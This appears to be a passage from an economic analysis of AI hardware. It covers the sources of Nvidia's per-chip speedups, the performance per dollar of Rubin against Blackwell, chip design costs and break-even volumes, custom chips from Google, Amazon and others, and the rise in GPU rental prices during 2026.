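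Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can generate text one token at a time, which is one reason real gains differ from those on paper. The table shows that a dollar spent on a GB300 buys only 1.5 times as much bandwidth as a dollar spent on an H100, and less than a dollar spent on a GB200 does. Memory capacity per chip grew faster than bandwidth, so large models fit on fewer chips.

Faster links between chips also help in ways that Epoch AI's measure does not count. A model too large for one chip has to be spread over several, and each must wait for the others' results before it can continue. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) estimates that a single copy of GPT-4's weights (the numbers it learned in training) took about 20 H100s. Nvidia's H100 servers connect eight chips at 0.9 terabytes per second each, while a Blackwell rack connects 72 at 1.8.

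### Where a thousandfold gain came from

In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, explained how the company had made a single chip about 1,000 times faster at running AI models in ten years. This trend is usually called Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a lecture at the National University of Singapore, Dally (2026) extended the account to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for a total speedup of 5,000 times.

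| Source | Kepler (2012) to H100 | Kepler to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 times | 32 times |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 times | about 13 times |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 times | 2 times |
| Process node | 2.5 times (28 to 5 nm) | 3 times (28 to 4 nm) |
| Second die | | 2 times |
| Total | 1,000 times | 5,000 times |

Dally gave no figure for instructions in the later lecture, so the factor of 13 is what remains after dividing the 5,000-fold gain by the other factors. That gain equals a little over twelve doublings. Shorter numbers contributed five of them, instructions nearly four, and the node about one and a half.

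These are gains per chip, and the chips also became larger, used more power and cost more, so the gains per dollar are different. The total also depends partly on what counts as an operation. Kepler did 3.94 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. Nvidia's figure for the H100 is 4,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, but half of those are multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The gain is about 127 times instead of 1,000 when measured in Epoch AI's bit-operations without the skipped multiplications.

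Dally's figure of 2.5 to 3 times for the node is based on performance per watt, which suits chips that reach their power limit before they run out of space. Measuring by density gives the node more credit, because density rose more than fivefold between 28 nanometers and N5, and designers needed that room for the extra multipliers. Dally also has a reason to credit Nvidia's designers over TSMC's factories. Still, his figure is within the range of energy savings that *Exstill* found for arithmetic between an old node and a recent one. Even a fivefold gain from the node would be a small part of either total.

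The contribution of special instructions is easier to check. Before a chip can multiply anything, it must fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. In Dally's figures, which are all for a 45-nanometer process, this overhead uses about 30 picojoules. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition uses only 1.5, so 95 percent of the energy is overhead. In 2017 Nvidia's Volta generation added an instruction that multiplies two small matrices at once, doing 64 multiplications and 64 additions on circuits Nvidia calls tensor cores. The overhead stayed at 30 picojoules while the arithmetic used 110. Each multiplication and addition then used 2.2 picojoules in total instead of 31.5, a 14-fold improvement.

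### Shorter numbers

AI chips have gone from 32 bits per number in Kepler to 4 in Blackwell. To multiply two numbers, a circuit combines every bit of one with every bit of the other and adds the results, as in long multiplication. Halving the length of both numbers therefore cuts the work to about a quarter. In Dally's table of circuit sizes, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier occupies 7,700 square micrometers and a 16-bit one occupies 1,640, so more than four of the smaller multipliers fit in the same space. Shorter numbers also take less work to move, but only in proportion to their length.

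By this rule, three halvings, from 32 to 16 to 8 to 4 bits, should give a gain of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 times. Dally's total is 32, so the last halving gave a gain of only about 2 times. A likely reason is that the wires and small memories that feed the multipliers can carry only twice as many 4-bit numbers as 8-bit ones.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, and a model loses accuracy if the chip rounds its weights too crudely. In 2023 Dally said that simply switching from 8 bits to 4 would make accuracy drop "precipitously", according to The Next Platform. Blackwell's 4-bit format, NVFP4, avoids most of that loss.

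The simpler method is to round extreme values to the edges of a narrower range. Suppose a model's weights run from −0.8 to 0.8, but most lie within 0.2 of zero. If the chip spreads 16 values over the whole range, they are 0.1 apart. If it covers only −0.2 to 0.2, they are 0.025 apart. The few weights outside that range are stored less accurately, but all the others are stored four times as precisely. Dally says that with the best choice of range, 4 bits are almost as accurate as 6 bits spread over the full range.

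The other method uses a separate scale for every 16 numbers instead of one for a whole layer of the model. Numbers in a small group vary less, so the 16 available values fit them better. Each scale takes 8 bits, which raises the average size of an NVFP4 number from 4 bits to 4.5.

Buyers who can use the shorter 4-bit format gain more per dollar than Epoch AI's measure suggests. The H100's shortest format has 8 bits, and the chip does two quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. A GB200 does ten quadrillion 4-bit operations a second for 1.42 times the price, which is 3.5 times as many per dollar. A buyer whose model needs 16-bit numbers gets the 1.76-fold improvement per dollar in Epoch AI's series. How much cheaper computing has become therefore depends heavily on how much rounding a model can tolerate, and training usually tolerates less than running a finished model.

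### Gains that are hard to repeat

The gains from shorter number formats have the clearest limit. Designers have halved the length of numbers three times since Kepler, to 4 bits, and two more halvings would bring it to 1. Dally expects chips to go well below 4 bits, and notes that some coding methods store less than one bit per number on average. But the methods that made 4-bit numbers workable took years of research, and each further step leaves fewer possible values. A 2-bit number has only four.

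Rubin can store each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026). Each block of 512 weights shares one table, which brings the average to 3.125 bits per weight. The 2.8 trillion weights of the model Kimi K3 would take up about 1,094 gigabytes instead of 1,575 in NVFP4, so they would fit in the memory of four Rubin chips instead of six. The chip still multiplies in 8 bits, so this saves memory but not arithmetic. Ibarra and colleagues expect the accuracy to depend on how well software chooses the tables, because each table has to serve 512 weights, while NVFP4 adjusts its scale every 16.

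Special instructions can now make chips only slightly more efficient. Dally estimates that the overhead uses about 11 percent of the energy in current chips, so removing all of it would allow only 12 percent more arithmetic for the same energy.

Sparsity never delivered its full factor of two. Since 2020 Nvidia's chips have been able to run twice as fast if two of every four weights are zero, but forcing half the weights to zero reduced accuracy, and Chu and colleagues report that programmers basically ignored the feature. Excluding sparsity reduces Dally's 5,000 to 2,500. Rubin instead uses zeros that occur naturally as the model runs. Nvidia lists 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second for Rubin with this feature and 35 quadrillion without it, a gain of at most 43 percent. Many engineers doubt that the actual gain will be close to that.

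Nvidia can add more dies to a package, but this raises the chip's cost and power use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Blackwell chips draw 1,000 to 1,400. A package with four dies would improve performance per dollar only if Nvidia again charged less for each die, or if the dies shared memory, links and other parts that cost more than the dies themselves. Replacing circuits for long number formats with circuits for short ones, as the GB300 does, also has a limit, because graphics, scientific computing and some AI training still need the longer formats.

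Dally told the Singapore audience that "some of the easy things have been mined", but that there was still room for several more doublings. He also said Nvidia was getting less from each new semiconductor process and more from its own designs.

### What 3 nanometers adds to Rubin

Rubin has 336 billion transistors, 60 percent more than Blackwell, on two logic dies of about the same size. TSMC's typical density gain for N3E is 30 percent. Much of the remaining increase probably comes from moving the circuits that communicate with other chips, which shrink poorly, onto small separate dies.

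Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 on 4-bit numbers, a gain that Chu and colleagues break into three factors. Rubin has 224 processor cores instead of 160, which makes it 1.4 times as fast. Its clock is 25 percent faster. The remaining factor of two comes from tensor cores that are twice as wide for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. Nvidia did not widen them for 16-bit numbers, where Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell.

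The 16-bit figure is the better guide to what the node contributed because it leaves out the widened tensor cores. It still overstates the node's contribution, since Rubin draws 1.3 to 1.6 times as much power as the most power-hungry Blackwell. Per watt, Rubin does between zero and 25 percent more 16-bit arithmetic. The logic alone has probably improved somewhat more, because the power ratings cover the whole package, including faster memory and links.

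Rubin's higher price offsets much of its performance gain. Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia will charge $55,000 per Rubin chip and that a whole rack will cost $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack, according to Tom's Hardware. The Rubin chips in a rack cost 57 percent more than the Blackwell chips they replace, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. The table combines these prices with Nvidia's published specifications and assumes that the GB300 is as fast as the GB200 on 16-bit numbers.

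| Rubin compared with GB300 | Per chip | Per dollar spent on chips | Per dollar spent on racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit arithmetic | 2.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 16-bit arithmetic | 1.6 times | 1.0 times | 0.8 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Memory capacity | 1.0 times | 0.6 times | 0.5 times |

The GB300 began shipping in the second quarter of 2025, and Rubin followed in the second half of 2026. Growth of 49 percent a year would have raised performance per dollar by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 over that time. Rubin falls short of that on chip prices and well short on rack prices. But in February 2026, before much of the rise in memory prices, Chu and colleagues estimated that a Rubin system cost about 45 percent more per chip than a GB300 system, which would give it 1.6 times the performance per dollar at 4 bits. The comparison is therefore sensitive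 to the price of memory.

Nvidia claims a far larger improvement, with Rubin producing tokens at a tenth of the GB200's cost. ServeTheHome reports that at the Hot Chips conference in 2026, Nvidia also claimed 10 to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 on long tasks for AI agents. Per-megawatt figures don't include the higher price of the chips, and the largest gains come from serving each user very quickly, which older racks do badly.

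Ibarra and colleagues estimated cost per token from CoreWeave's tests of a pre-production Rubin rack. They estimated that a Rubin chip costs 1.9 times as much to own per hour of use as a Blackwell GB200, but it produced about 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar when each user received up to 100 tokens a second. That lies between Rubin's gains per dollar of ownership in memory bandwidth (1.2 times) and 4-bit arithmetic (1.8 times), as one would expect from a task that needs both. At 200 tokens a second, Rubin produced about three times as many tokens per dollar. The test used DeepSeek R1, an older model small enough to suit Blackwell, so Rubin's lead could be larger with the biggest current models.

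Rubin's advantage looks much bigger against the GB200's 2025 results, nearly eight times at 150 tokens a second and five times at 200. But better software has since cut the GB200's cost per token at 200 tokens a second by a factor of about 1.7 in roughly a year. Dally says that six months of software tuning similarly made the H100 2.5 to 3 times faster on a standard set of tests. Epoch AI's series leaves out these gains because it uses each chip's peak speed, which software doesn't change.

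## What does chip design cost, and who earns it back?

Designing a chip for the newest node probably costs a few hundred million dollars, somewhat less than the often-quoted $725 million. Either sum is small for a company that needs hundreds of thousands of AI chips, but crippling for one that will sell only ten thousand. Nvidia earns enough gross profit in under two weeks to cover a quarter's research spending. Google and Amazon also seem to have recovered their design costs, mostly because using their own chips lets them avoid paying Nvidia's margin.

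### What the money buys

Design starts with architecture, when engineers decide how many arithmetic units and how much memory a chip will have, and how data will move between them. They then write code that specifies what each circuit does in each clock cycle. Verification engineers simulate that code to find mistakes before the chip is manufactured. In physical design, the team turns the code into a layout of billions of transistors and wires. It also licenses finished blocks, such as processor cores from Arm, and rents specialized design software. Then it pays for photomasks and test wafers. If the first chips have a serious fault, the team has to correct the layout and pay for new masks, a process called a respin.

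Most published totals for chip design costs come from one consulting firm, International Business Strategies (IBS). It estimates that designing a fairly large 2-nanometer chip costs $725 million, including about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. That leaves about $257 million for architecture, physical design, licensed blocks, masks and test runs. Software is the largest item because customers can't use a new processor without it, and the spending continues for as long as they use the chip.

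SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* says verification takes up to 70 percent of a project's total effort. In the IBS estimate, it is 21 percent of the cost, or 37 percent without software. These figures don't really conflict, because the 70 percent is the top of a range and measures effort, not money.

### Estimates that shrink with age

IBS's $542.2 million figure for 5 nanometers dates from 2018. Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost?* finds that IBS's estimates from that year were much lower than its older ones. ETNews' *Increase in costs for smaller micro-processes* gives later estimates, in which the 5-nanometer figure is also lower.

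| Node | Earlier IBS estimate | Later IBS estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $85 million | $51 million | −40% |
| 16/14 nm | $310 million | $106 million | −66% |
| 5 nm | $542 million | $416 million | −23% |
| 3 nm | $590 million | | |
| 2 nm | $725 million | | |

If the 2-nanometer estimate drops by 23 to 66 percent, it will be $250 million to $560 million. Semiconductor Engineering applies the same kind of discount to the 2018 figures and gets about $280 million for a 5-nanometer chip. According to ETNews, IBS reports the maximum cost of a design.

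It isn't clear whether IBS's early estimates were too high or whether design gets that much cheaper as a node matures. The answer matters to the first companies to use a node. Marc Swinnen of Ansys, a maker of design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that the headline numbers come from companies like Apple, which spend 18 months and employ hundreds of designers on a new chip at a new node. A company that starts two years later has better tools and can learn from earlier companies' mistakes.

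The main objection to the IBS figures is that nobody designs a chip from scratch. Companies reuse circuit blocks, test programs and software from the last generation, and use one architecture across a family of products. Arm says one customer saved 80 engineering years on a server chip by starting from Arm's ready-made designs. AI chips are also easier to design than their size suggests, because much of the die is one arithmetic unit repeated thousands of times.

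Startups provide the best evidence that a chip can cost much less than IBS estimates. *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* reports that several startups SemiAnalysis worked with had made 7-nanometer chips for $50 million to $75 million, including all their software, compared with IBS's 2022 figure of $217 million. Innovium, a maker of networking chips, raised $402 million and still had $145 million when Marvell bought it in 2021. It had therefore spent roughly $257 million of its investors' money on three generations of chips, the last at 7 nanometers. Neither example shows what a very large 2-nanometer AI chip costs, and Semiconductor Engineering concedes that the IBS figures are the right order of magnitude for leading-edge designs.

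The $725 million figure has also been reported as a different cost. In June 2025 the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times published the figure, citing supply chain sources. TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit* (2025) relayed it as the cost of developing a single chip, while TechNode's *TSMC nears 2nm rollout with per wafer prices climbing to $30,000* (2025) relayed it as the cost of taking the 2-nanometer process from research to mass production. The first interpretation matches the IBS estimate exactly, so the newspaper was probably repeating that estimate and shouldn't count as a second source.

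### How many chips it takes to break even

A company that now buys AI chips can work out when designing its own would pay:

break-even volume = design cost ÷ saving per chip

Suppose the company pays $32,000 for a chip that costs $6,400 to make, roughly as a B200 buyer does. Making an equally good chip at that cost would save $25,600 per chip, so a $725 million design would pay for itself after about 28,000 chips. A $250 million design would take about 10,000.

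That is too optimistic for almost any real company. Most hire a design partner, which turns their plans into a finished layout, manages production with TSMC and the memory makers, and charges a margin. Some designs fail or arrive too late to use. A first chip also usually does less useful work than Nvidia's, partly because its software is less mature. The table adds these problems one at a time, using invented but moderate numbers.

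| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Saving per Nvidia chip replaced | Nvidia chips replaced at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own chip costs $6,400 and matches Nvidia's | $25,600 | 28,000 |
| A design partner's margin doubles the cost to $12,800 | $19,200 | 38,000 |
| One design in three fails | $19,200 | 57,000 |
| It takes two of the company's chips to do the work of one | $6,400 | 170,000 |

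Performance matters most. A mediocre chip triples the break-even volume even though it is cheap, and the table doesn't count the extra servers and power needed to run twice as many chips. The company also has to reach the break-even volume again with each generation. Nvidia's GB300 and Rubin came out little more than a year apart, so a custom chip that takes three years to pay for itself will spend most of that time competing with better chips.

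Volume also determines how much the design adds to the cost of each chip. A $725 million design adds $7,250 per chip over 100,000 chips, which is more than a B200 costs to make. It adds $145 per chip over five million, about as many as Nvidia's Blackwell line. For this reason, SemiAnalysis argues that the cost per transistor kept falling at 5 and 3 nanometers, but only for companies that buy a great many wafers. Analysts who find that it stopped falling mostly count only wafer prices, so including design costs makes smaller nodes look even worse for companies that buy fewer wafers.

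### What Nvidia spends and earns

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, slightly more than double the year before, with a gross margin of 74.8 percent. Operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion. Operating income was $77.5 billion, or 67 percent of revenue.

The research figures below come from Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2025, 2026). The last row is an estimate that assumes research made up 83 percent of operating expenses, as in April.

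| Quarter ending | Revenue | Research and development | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | $3.4 billion | 9.7% |
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.0 billion | 9.1% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $4.7 billion | 8.3% |
| April 2026 | $81.6 billion | $6.3 billion | 7.7% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | about $7.6 billion | about 6.6% |

Nvidia nearly doubled its research spending in the 18 months to April 2026, but that spending kept falling as a share of revenue. Nine or ten days of gross profit covered research spending for the whole April quarter.

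Nvidia's research spending in the April quarter would have paid for nearly nine 2-nanometer designs at the IBS price of $725 million each. Nvidia doesn't design nine such chips a quarter, so most of the money evidently goes to other things, including software, networking, complete racks and the computing its own engineers use. A rival that spends $725 million on one chip gets a processor but still lacks most of what Nvidia's customers pay for.

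Component prices threaten Nvidia's profit far more than design costs do. The company expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72 percent in the quarter to January 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). On the $130 billion of revenue it forecasts, that drop would cost about $4.3 billion, or as much as six designs at the IBS price. Blackwood's *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (2026) points to the shift toward whole racks, which combine Nvidia's processors with memory and other parts that have different cost structures. Memory price increases in 2027 will add to the pressure. Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that rising costs have already led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year. Buyers will therefore probably pay for part of the increase.

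### Google's and Amazon's chips

According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e has 5.9 times the H100's peak performance per dollar, Amazon's Trainium2 has 4.4 times, and Nvidia's GB300 has 2.3 times. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Google's engineers get about two and a half times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's.

Most of that gap arises because Epoch AI's prices for Nvidia chips include Nvidia's margin, while its prices for Google and Amazon chips are what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. Epoch AI names Broadcom as Google's long-standing partner, and Marvell and Alchip as two of the outside firms that support Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs. These partners also charge a margin, but it is typically smaller than Nvidia's.

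One way to correct for this is to price the custom chips at Nvidia's 74.8 percent gross margin, or about four times their cost. The advantage of Google's TPU over the H100 then shrinks from 5.9 times to about 1.5, and that of Amazon's Trainium2 from 4.4 to about 1.1. The GB200, at 1.76 times the H100, would be better value than either. Nvidia's margin therefore accounts for most of the TPU's lead over the H100, nearly all of Trainium2's, and all of both chips' lead over the GB200.

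That correction is slightly unfair to Google and Amazon because it puts Nvidia's margin on top of the partner's, a problem that comparing production costs avoids. If a GB200 costs about as much to make as a B200, Nvidia gets roughly ten times the computing per dollar that an H100 buyer gets. Google's chip would match that if its partner kept a gross margin of about 42 percent, which is plausible. On paper, Google and Nvidia probably make computing at a similar cost but differ in who keeps the profit.

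Google and Amazon save billions of dollars by using their own chips instead of paying Nvidia's profit. Epoch AI's figures add up to about $10 billion of TPU v6e purchases from the third quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. GB300s with the same peak computing power would have cost about $25 billion. Amazon spent about $5.7 billion on Trainium2 over two years, and equivalent GB300s would have cost nearly $11 billion. The savings, about $15 billion for Google and $5 billion for Amazon, are many times any plausible design cost.

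These savings assume that customers' programs use the same share of each chip's peak speed, which is unlikely because Nvidia's software is more mature and most AI developers already know it. If the custom chips reached only half the share of peak speed that a GB300 does, Google would still have saved about $2.6 billion, but Amazon would have lost about $300 million on Trainium2, even before design costs.

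Outside customers can't expect the same bargain. Google and Broadcom recently began selling TPUs directly, and Google and Amazon rent out their chips through their clouds. In both cases the seller adds a margin that the 5.9 and 4.4 figures don't include.

### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Epoch AI does not track Microsoft's Maia or Meta's MTIA chips. When Microsoft introduced Maia 200 in January 2026, it said the chip gave 30 percent better performance per dollar than the newest hardware in its data centers, a much more modest figure than Google's 5.9. With a 30 percent gain, replacing a $32,000 Nvidia chip saves about $7,400, so a $725 million design breaks even after replacing about 98,000 chips. A company of Microsoft's size can reach that number, but it has much less margin than Google if a chip generation performs poorly.

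To earn back its design cost, OpenAI is relying on chips it has not yet bought. In October 2025 it announced plans to design chips with Broadcom and deploy 10 gigawatts of them by the end of 2029. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that would be five million chips, enough that the design cost per chip would hardly matter. The risk is that OpenAI builds only a small part of the 10 gigawatts, or that the first generation disappoints and it has to pay for a second before the savings begin.

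None of these companies has stopped buying from Nvidia. Nvidia's November results list Google's and Microsoft's clouds among the first to run Rubin racks, and Meta plans to deploy more of them, according to TechPowerUp. Cloud customers often want Nvidia's chips specifically, and no company can currently get enough of any AI chip. A custom chip may also help a company negotiate lower prices with Nvidia, but there is little sign of that in Nvidia's margin yet. Nvidia forecasts a decline in its margin, but this coincides with an increase in the price of memory, which custom chips also need.

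### What AI tools change

Designers need better tools just to keep up with growing chip complexity. According to SemiAnalysis, complexity grows about 50 percent a year and design productivity only about 20 percent. At those rates, the effort needed to design a leading chip grows 25 percent a year, or 56 percent over a two-year node cycle.

Companies that sell design software have added machine learning to their tools, mainly to try far more layouts than engineers could and to find bugs faster. Google has used its own system, AlphaChip, to place blocks of circuits on several generations of TPU, though other researchers dispute how much better its layouts are than those of conventional tools. Frank Schirrmeister of Arteris, which licenses chip components, told Semiconductor Engineering that every additional layout a team explores uses computing time, so the cost shifts from salaries to computing.

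Nvidia's operating expenses rose 36 percent in the year to October 2025, and the company listed computing and infrastructure first among the causes, ahead of pay. Some of that computing is for training AI models, not designing chips. Nvidia's research spending rose 58 percent in the year to April 2026, so if AI tools are making each design cheaper, the company is using the savings to design more.

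If the tools halved both verification and software costs in the IBS estimate, a 2-nanometer design would cost about $490 million instead of $725 million, and break-even would fall from 28,000 chips to about 19,000. That would help a startup a lot but make almost no difference to Nvidia, which would gain far more from the time saved. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter, by Shilov's account, or about $1.5 billion a week. Even if half of those sales replaced Blackwell sales, launching one week earlier would bring in as much extra revenue as the whole design costs.

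### Who can still afford the newest node

By June 2025, Apple, MediaTek, Qualcomm, AMD, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had reportedly booked 2-nanometer capacity, according to TechNode. TrendForce also lists Nvidia and Broadcom. All are large companies that either sell chips in great numbers or run their own data centers.

Startups have made 7-nanometer chips cheaply, which suggests that ETNews was too pessimistic about design costs when it concluded in 2022 that 3 nanometers was practically out of reach for small and medium-sized designers without a large investor. Small companies have a harder time selling enough chips to justify the newest node over the one before it.

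By the IBS estimates, a 2-nanometer design costs $135 million more than a 3-nanometer one. For the two-kilowatt chip described earlier, the lower power use is worth about $1,900 to $2,250 over the chip's life, and the silicon costs between $210 more and $100 less. Even if the designer could charge buyers for the entire saving, it would need to sell roughly 60,000 to 80,000 chips to recover the extra design cost. A 200-watt chip saves a tenth as much electricity, so its designer would need to sell at least ten times as many. Phone makers can sell that many, but a startup with a specialized AI chip usually can't, and a respin would increase the number it needs to sell.

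Such companies can stay a node behind and improve from there. Patel and Ahmad explain that a company can move an N5 design to N5P, which is 7 percent faster, without redoing its circuit blocks. It can also move to N4, either by keeping the N5 design rules, which is cheap but brings only part of the benefit, or by redoing the logic with N4's own building blocks, which takes more engineering but makes the chip a little smaller. MediaTek chose the cheaper option and had an N4 phone chip out soon after the node became available. Designers could not move from the original N3 to N3E this way because the two versions need different circuit blocks, and many skipped the original N3.

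Companies can also save money by designing less of the system. Nvidia is opening its rack platform to other companies' processors through NVLink Fusion, which it is extending with MediaTek, according to TechPowerUp. A company that joins can focus on its own logic die and use Nvidia's links between chips. That lowers the cost of entry, but Nvidia then earns something from chips meant to replace its own.

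## What does an hour of computing cost, and why did rents rise in 2026?

A Blackwell chip costs its owner roughly $3 to $4 per hour of use, but in late November 2026 renters were paying about $9 to $11. Nearly all of that gap opened during the year because demand grew much faster than the supply of chips, memory and power, and the extra money went to those who already owned chips.

### The parts of a GPU-hour

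The largest cost is the chip itself. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) uses a simple formula for it:

hardware cost per hour = purchase price ÷ (years of use × 8,760 hours × share of hours in use)

A GB300 rack at about $4 million costs $55,600 for each of its 72 chips, or $1.27 per chip-hour over five years of constant use. The same calculation for a Rubin rack at $7.8 million gives $2.47 per chip-hour.

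Published estimates give a rough figure for the remaining costs. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the land, building, electrical systems and cooling for a GB200 rack at about $1.5 million, and the yearly running cost at $190,000, including $105,000 for electricity. The table spreads the $1.5 million over fifteen years at 9.33 percent interest, the rate used in *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), which also assumes that a chip is busy 70 percent of the time. The table raises building and electricity costs by 50 percent for Rubin because it draws more power.

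| Cost per chip per hour | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, over five years | $1.27 | $2.47 |
| Data center, over fifteen years | $0.16 | $0.24 |
| Electricity, repairs and other running costs | $0.30 | $0.38 |
| Interest | $0.52 | $0.95 |
| Total if the chip is always busy | $2.25 | $4.04 |
| Idle time (busy 70% of hours) | $0.96 | $1.73 |
| Total per busy hour | $3.21 | $5.77 |

Idle time is the largest cost after the hardware. On a long contract, the customer pays for every hour, used or not, and so bears this cost instead of the cloud company. Electricity accounts for only about 17 cents of the GB300's total hourly cost.

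The totals are somewhat low because they leave out storage, the network between racks, and most of the cloud company's staff and software. *Who Pays for Thinking?* adds 18 percent to the price of the servers for storage and the network, which would add about 30 cents an hour to the GB300 before idle time. If staff and software cost another 30 cents (a guess), a busy hour would cost about $4.

Another model gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center full of GB200 servers costs $8.5 million per megawatt per year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GB300 chips. At that ratio, Epoch AI's estimate is about $2.00 per chip for every hour of the year, a little below the $2.25 in the table, as expected because the GB200 is cheaper. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the servers at 60 percent of the data center's total cost.

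### How rents fell, then rose

Rents mostly fell for two years. The H100 has the longest price record, in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite index combines cloud and marketplace prices with surveys of contract prices. The other column shows the price range for the middle half of one-year contracts.

| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
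| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

The one-year rate rose almost 40 percent between October and March, from about $1.70 to $2.35. Most people in the business had expected rents to keep falling, because Blackwell was so much cheaper per computation.

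SemiAnalysis attributes the rise in rents mainly to demand. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which call a model repeatedly to finish one task, used far more computing than chatbots had, as did image and video generators. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in one quarter, and it and other AI companies raised money to spend on chips.

Supply tightened at the same time. When memory prices jumped in January, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or dropped projects that no longer looked profitable. AI companies also renewed their leases on old H100s and H200s, so those chips didn't come back on the market. By March nearly every provider had sold out, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

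Sellers used their new bargaining power to raise prices. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that rents for Blackwell chips rose 48 percent in two months, from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour. CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum contract from one year to three. Amazon raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia servers by 20 percent that summer, according to ARPU.

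### Why the indexes differ

In September and October 2026, renting an H100 cost $2 to $11 an hour. According to *AquiLLM* (2026), specialist clouds advertised $2 to $3.50, and hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, advertised $7 to $11. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the median advertised price among 34 providers was $3.53, while an index of completed rentals at neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in AI chips, was $2.74.

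Advertised prices are the least reliable guide to what people pay. In October 2025 CoreWeave listed a GB200 rack at $756 an hour, or $10.50 per chip. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* uses such list prices to conclude that an AI data center pays for itself in about a year, though it warns that contract discounts would lengthen the payback. In February 2026 Blackwell chips were renting for $2.75 an hour. At that rate, a $4.5 million rack and its share of the building would take about three years to pay for themselves, even if the rack were rented every hour.

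Contract length matters as much. Cloud companies rent out leftover capacity by the hour, sell smaller customers contracts of one to three years, and sign four- or five-year deals with AI companies for tens of thousands of chips. Most of the money is in contracts, which are negotiated privately. Hourly prices can also stay flat for months while the chips sell out, so they reflect a shortage late or not at all. SemiAnalysis' composite H100 index barely moved between October and March, while its one-year rate rose by almost 40 percent. The composite gives extra weight to hyperscalers, which had kept their prices largely unchanged while smaller rivals cut theirs, according to TrendForce.

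Longer contracts normally earn a discount, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April 2026 that they were not always cheaper than renting by the hour, because some companies would pay extra to be sure of having chips later. The finding came from Silicon Data, which publishes rental indexes.

Prices rose most steeply in the index from Ornn, a company that sells GPU price data and bases this index on completed deals. Tunguz reports that Ornn's B200 price in late April was $4.95 an hour, about $1.80 above the H200, when SemiAnalysis' composite had the B200 at $3.68. By November 23, Ornn's price was $9.07 for the B200 and $6.53 for the H200, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026).

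The rises most often quoted for the period from January to early December are 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100. They probably come from more than one index:

- The H200 figure fits Ornn's level. A 160 percent rise to about $6.90 implies a rent of $2.65 in January, which is plausible given $3.15 in late April.
- The B200 figure is too low for Ornn, whose price in November was more than three times the $2.75 of February. It would fit an index that read about $3 in January and $6.60 in December. Early December readings for the B200 ranged from about $6.60 to $8.90.
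- The H100 figure can't come from SemiAnalysis' composite unless that index reached $3.80, well above what neocloud customers were paying in the autumn. It is more likely to reflect neocloud or contract prices.

The H100's rent rose only a little compared with the H200's, although the two chips differ mainly in memory. On November 28 the H200 rented for $6.88 and the H100 for $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Renters were evidently paying for memory more than for arithmetic, perhaps because the models they want to run no longer fit well in the H100's 80 gigabytes.

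### How rent can stay above cost

High rents normally attract new supply. At the late November price of $10.85 an hour, a B300 that is busy 70 percent of the time brings in about $66,500 a year. After running costs and the chip's share of the building's cost, that would repay the $55,600 price of a similar GB300 in about eleven months. Anyone who could buy more chips at that price would do so, and rents would fall toward $3 or $4 an hour.

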